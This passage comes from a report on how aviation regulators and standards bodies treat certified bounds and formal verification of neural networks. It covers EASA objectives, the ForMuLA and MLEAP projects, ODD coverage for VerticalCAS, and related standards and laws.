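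Another objective requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Unlike a certified bound, a generalisation bound limits the gap between a network's average error on its training data and its average error in service. It holds with a stated probability and assumes that the training data come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

EASA gives a formula based on the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns a type of network can fit. For n training examples and a VC dimension of d, the gap is below

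√[(d·log(2n/d) + log(1/δ))/n]

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Take d = 13,305, the number of weights and biases in one of the older ACAS Xu networks, which is probably too low for a network with several layers. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a gap of 26 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 1.65 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and suggests using a large separate test set instead.

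#### Stability and robustness

EASA uses *stability* to mean how well a network copes with ordinary fluctuations in its inputs, such as sensor noise. Objective LM-12 requires the applicant to verify stability over the whole ODD, and LM-16 requires the applicant to confirm that the verification covered it. EASA suggests using a set of verification cases that includes normal inputs, edge cases and corner cases. If those cases are single test points, certified bounds on boxes that together cover the ODD would match the objective's wording better.

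For performance, LM-16 suggests covering all pairs of ODD parameters. With five parameters and ten values each, about 120 well-chosen tests include every combination of two values, while covering every combination of all five would take 100,000 tests. The 120 tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three parameters take particular values at once.

Objective LM-13 concerns *robustness*, which is performance in adverse conditions such as fog, inputs outside the ODD or inputs chosen to cause errors. EASA calls formal methods a promising means of compliance for this objective, but adds that in current research they appear "limited to local evaluations". It suggests using them to search for harmful inputs, which the developer could then add to the training data.

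The remark about local evaluations describes image networks well, but it is too pessimistic about small controllers with a few inputs, because current tools can cover their whole input ranges.

EASA expects more from formal methods when a developer converts the trained network into the installed program. Under objective IMP-06, the applicant must show that conversion and optimisation have not harmed the network's properties, which EASA expects to require specific methods, such as formal methods. Rounding the spike network's constants to two decimals would fail this requirement. IMP-07 also requires the applicant to assess differences between the computer used for training and the one used for verification, unless the applicant does all verification of the network's properties on the installed platform. EASA notes that graphics processors will need separate guidance.

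The paper rules out networks that continue to learn in service. If a developer retrains a network for a new task, the learning objectives apply again. An update would therefore have to meet those objectives even if its weights stayed within a permitted set, such as those Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute.

### The bearing-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated how formal methods could support these objectives. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their project, which ended in April 2023. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error doesn't directly affect a flight in progress.

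Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe the estimator as a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at many places in its input. Its inputs include condition indicators, which measure the bearing's state over a period. The developers expressed two requirements, stability and monotonicity, as mathematical properties. Stability limits how much the estimate may change when the inputs change slightly. Monotonicity concerns how the estimate responds to an indicator that follows a trend over the whole period, rather than to a rise in one input at a single moment.

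Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, checked local versions of the global requirements at the points of the test dataset. They combined bound propagation with a search for violations, much as Ducoffe and colleagues did for the Airbus stress surrogate. Kirov and colleagues left for future work both experimental evidence for replacing global properties with local ones and a mathematical limit on the error this introduces.

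EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its key objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks with many inputs. The project therefore supports using formal methods as part of the evidence, but it gives no example of an approval based on certified bounds over a whole ODD.

Industry has used the project's results in its own plans. In the 2024 slides on the stress surrogate, Ducoffe placed local stability checks under robustness in the draft ARP6983 process and cited ForMuLA for showing that a network has no unintended functions. Ducoffe also proposed partial monotonicity as a possible requirement for surrogates.

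### What MLEAP found

EASA's next research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), was a two-year study of data, generalisation and robustness by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) presents their conclusions, which don't bind EASA.

The project used three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and replacing the ACAS Xu tables. Engineers define success differently in these tasks. The goal for speech was to get at most 10% of the words wrong, and the goal for damage detection was 95% accuracy. For ACAS Xu, the network had to reproduce the tables completely.

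Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and most had not been designed to measure completeness. No method was sufficient alone, so experts have to combine several and interpret the results. Some methods gave useful information about tables and images, but those for recorded speech did not.

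The project also reviewed generalisation bounds and warned that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who selected networks by such a measure could choose worse ones. EASA used early findings in its 2024 concept paper and expects the final ones to support its rulemaking and work on industry standards.

### One data point per bin

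Stefani and Christensen, who also worked on the grid-point tests of HCAS and VCAS, have since turned EASA's hypercubes into a numerical test with colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) divides the ODD into bins and counts a bin as covered if at least one data point from an executed scenario lies in it. Coverage is sufficient only when every relevant bin is covered.

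The method was applied to VerticalCAS, with relative altitude divided into 100 bins of 30 ft, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 bins of 200 ft per minute, and time to closest approach into 60 bins of one second. There are also nine possible previous advisories. The number of combinations was then reduced.

| Stage | Combinations | Covered by existing data |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | Not reported |
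| Previous advisory combined into one bin, intruder in level flight | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| States judged unable to lead to a conflict removed | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The last stage removes altitude differences that the aircraft cannot close in the remaining time. A conflict occurs only if the aircraft come within 100 ft vertically, and the pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft per minute. With ten seconds left, it can close 533 ft, so starting differences above 633 ft are irrelevant. The researchers also removed all states in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

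The existing data had 1.97 million rows, but they were concentrated in a small part of the ODD. The scenarios came from earlier studies and were not designed for coverage, so the low percentages are unsurprising. The method produces a list of every empty bin, which the developer can use to design new scenarios. Stefani and colleagues criticise ForMuLA's own check of data completeness because it did not specify the size of the subspaces and relied on looking at a plot.

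They argue that their reductions discard no safety-relevant combination, but this is doubtful for two of them. VerticalCAS uses a separate network for each previous advisory, so one data point in a combined bin may test only one of nine networks. Removing states in which the aircraft are moving apart assumes that the advisory won't reverse this movement, but the ACAS Xu networks did reverse it in one of Bak and Tran's encounters.

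#### What a bound on each bin would add

Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a data point in a bin shows only that someone tested there, not that the network behaves correctly throughout the bin. A certified bound on the bin would provide this missing evidence for any requirement on the network's output.

Bounds could also make some of the reductions unnecessary. In the ACAS Xu study, DeepPoly took about three milliseconds per box. At that speed, one pass over all 55.3 million VerticalCAS combinations would take about two days. This estimate is rough because the networks and requirements differ, and slower solvers would have to examine the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided.

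A bound would not show which advisory is correct. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a Collins method that divides the input space into regions and proves that the network's error stays below a threshold in each. Such a proof requires knowing the correct output, or justified limits on it, throughout the region. A bound also doesn't show that the bins include every input the network will receive in service, or that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart.

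Certified bounds would not replace test data under EASA's current wording, because Objective DM-08 suggests that the test data should cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). An applicant could use the bounds for the stability objectives but would still have to fill the ODD's bins with data, unless EASA accepted another means of compliance.

### Proposals and standards in aviation

The concept paper is one step towards binding rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes "detailed specifications" on trustworthy AI to create "a comprehensive AI-trustworthiness regulatory framework". According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data, and encourages controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

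Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA had also yet to publish a second proposal, which will set requirements for individual areas of aviation. The EASA terms of reference for this work cover crew licensing, air traffic management, drones and aerodromes as well as aircraft design.

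EASA also published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue, which is still guidance, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and systems that can operate without a person present.

According to the conference paper, an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified, but it does if people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check. An applicant could apply the same reasoning to an AI-based tool that searches for proofs, provided a trustworthy checker verifies every proof.

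Industry is developing ED-324/ARP6983, the machine-learning standard whose draft Gabreau and colleagues used for their ACAS Xu assurance case. According to Cofer in 2023, the American draft, then called AS6983, would address unintended behaviour by requiring developers to show generalisation, stability and robustness. Cofer defines generalisation as the response to inputs that are within the ODD but "between" the training points, which is the question certified bounds address.

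Cofer's suggestions for the first applications depend on how serious a failure would be and how complex the network is. If a failure would have only minor effects, the developer could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For the most critical functions, Cofer would start with networks that have a few numerical sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. The developer could rule out unintended behaviour through formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Cofer also suggests rounding the inputs to the training points, as Christensen and colleagues later did with grid points.

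In an example of such an analysis from the talk, Collins used the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. As expected, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored research into a different way of organising the evidence, called *Overarching Properties*. In a 2026 GE report, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply it to a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. The developer shows that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system behaves that way under foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. A certified bound could help support the last two claims. The report is research and does not create a new means of compliance.

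NASA (2024) has similarly compiled the evidence that developers need for learned components in aircraft. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has drafted a special condition, an additional requirement for a design that existing rules don't adequately cover. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning and draws on EASA's framework.

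An applicant in late 2026 still works mainly with general safety rules and project-specific agreements. 14 CFR 25.21, for example, already allows inference between tested aircraft loadings, but a regulator has to judge separately whether such an inference is reasonable for a neural network.

### Other sectors and the EU AI Act

The clearest international reference to certified bounds is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a voluntary standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers properties such as stability, sensitivity and reachability over a declared domain of inputs. A related draft, ISO/IEC 42119-3, addresses the verification of AI systems more generally and recommends formal methods for safety-critical uses and for demonstrating robustness. Neither document requires a regulator to accept a particular proof.

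For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 gives voluntary guidance on AI safety, and its recommendations for high-risk systems include formal methods. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is binding. It requires a car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, if the cut-in was visible early enough and the time to collision exceeds v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula applies to a continuous range of speeds, but the regulation does not require a proof over that range, and authorities check compliance through audits and a finite number of tests.

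The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to be tested against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. It does not mention certified bounds as a form of evidence. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that amendments have postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. The Act mostly leaves the requirements for aircraft and motor vehicles to sector-specific law, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

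The Act's high-risk framework applies more directly to some products, including medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a device together with a plan for future changes to its AI model. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the permitted changes and how it will validate them. Certified limits on the weights or outputs could be part of such a plan, but the usual evidence is performance on test data.

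The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI safety components used to manage the electricity supply. A certified bound on a voltage or a power flow could support a claim of robustness, but the Act does not require such a bound.

| Document | Status | Treatment of bounds over ranges |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333, airborne software | Voluntary standard that regulators accept | Allowed if the analysis meets its conditions |
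| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Guidance | Formal methods named, but a proof over the whole ODD not required |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, neural networks | Voluntary standard | Named, as formal proofs over a domain of inputs |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3, AI systems | Draft | Formal methods named |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Formal methods named |
| UN Regulation 157, lane keeping | Binding where adopted | Requirement covers a range, but no proof over it required |
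| EU AI Act, including medical devices and electricity supply | Binding, with high-risk duties from 2027 and 2028 | Absent, but usable as supporting evidence |

### What an applicant could file

No aviation authority has published a standard evidence file for a neural network with certified bounds. An applicant could organise its own around the assumptions the bounds depend on. The table lists possible evidence for each assumption and the closest objectives in EASA's 2024 paper.

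| Assumption | Evidence to file | Closest objectives |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement describes safe behaviour | Its derivation from the system's safety assessment, with an independent review | DA-02, DA-07 |
| The set of inputs contains everything the ODD can produce | Ranges and dependencies traced to the ODD, sensor error limits, and recorded flights checked against the set | DA-03, DA-07, DM-08 |
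| The correct output behaves as assumed between reference points | A physical argument for the slope limit or monotonicity, and a check of all pairs of reference points | LM-04, though it requires only a statistical bound |
| The bounds cover the whole set | The record of cuts, the bound for every box, and the coordinates of all undecided boxes | LM-12, LM-16 |
| The proof is correct | A soundness argument, and proof certificates checked by a qualified program | None specific; DO-333 gives the conditions |
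| The installed program matches the verified model | A rounding allowance or a fixed order of operations, and tests on the installed hardware | IMP-04, IMP-06, IMP-07 |
| The installed weights are the verified ones | A version record and a checksum that match the file the checker read | CM-01 |
| Safe single decisions lead to safe behaviour over time | A reachability proof, flight tests of the motion model, and measured limits on delays | DA-10 |
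| Conditions in service stay within the ODD | A monitor that detects inputs outside the set, a tested fallback, and recorded data from service | DA-02 |
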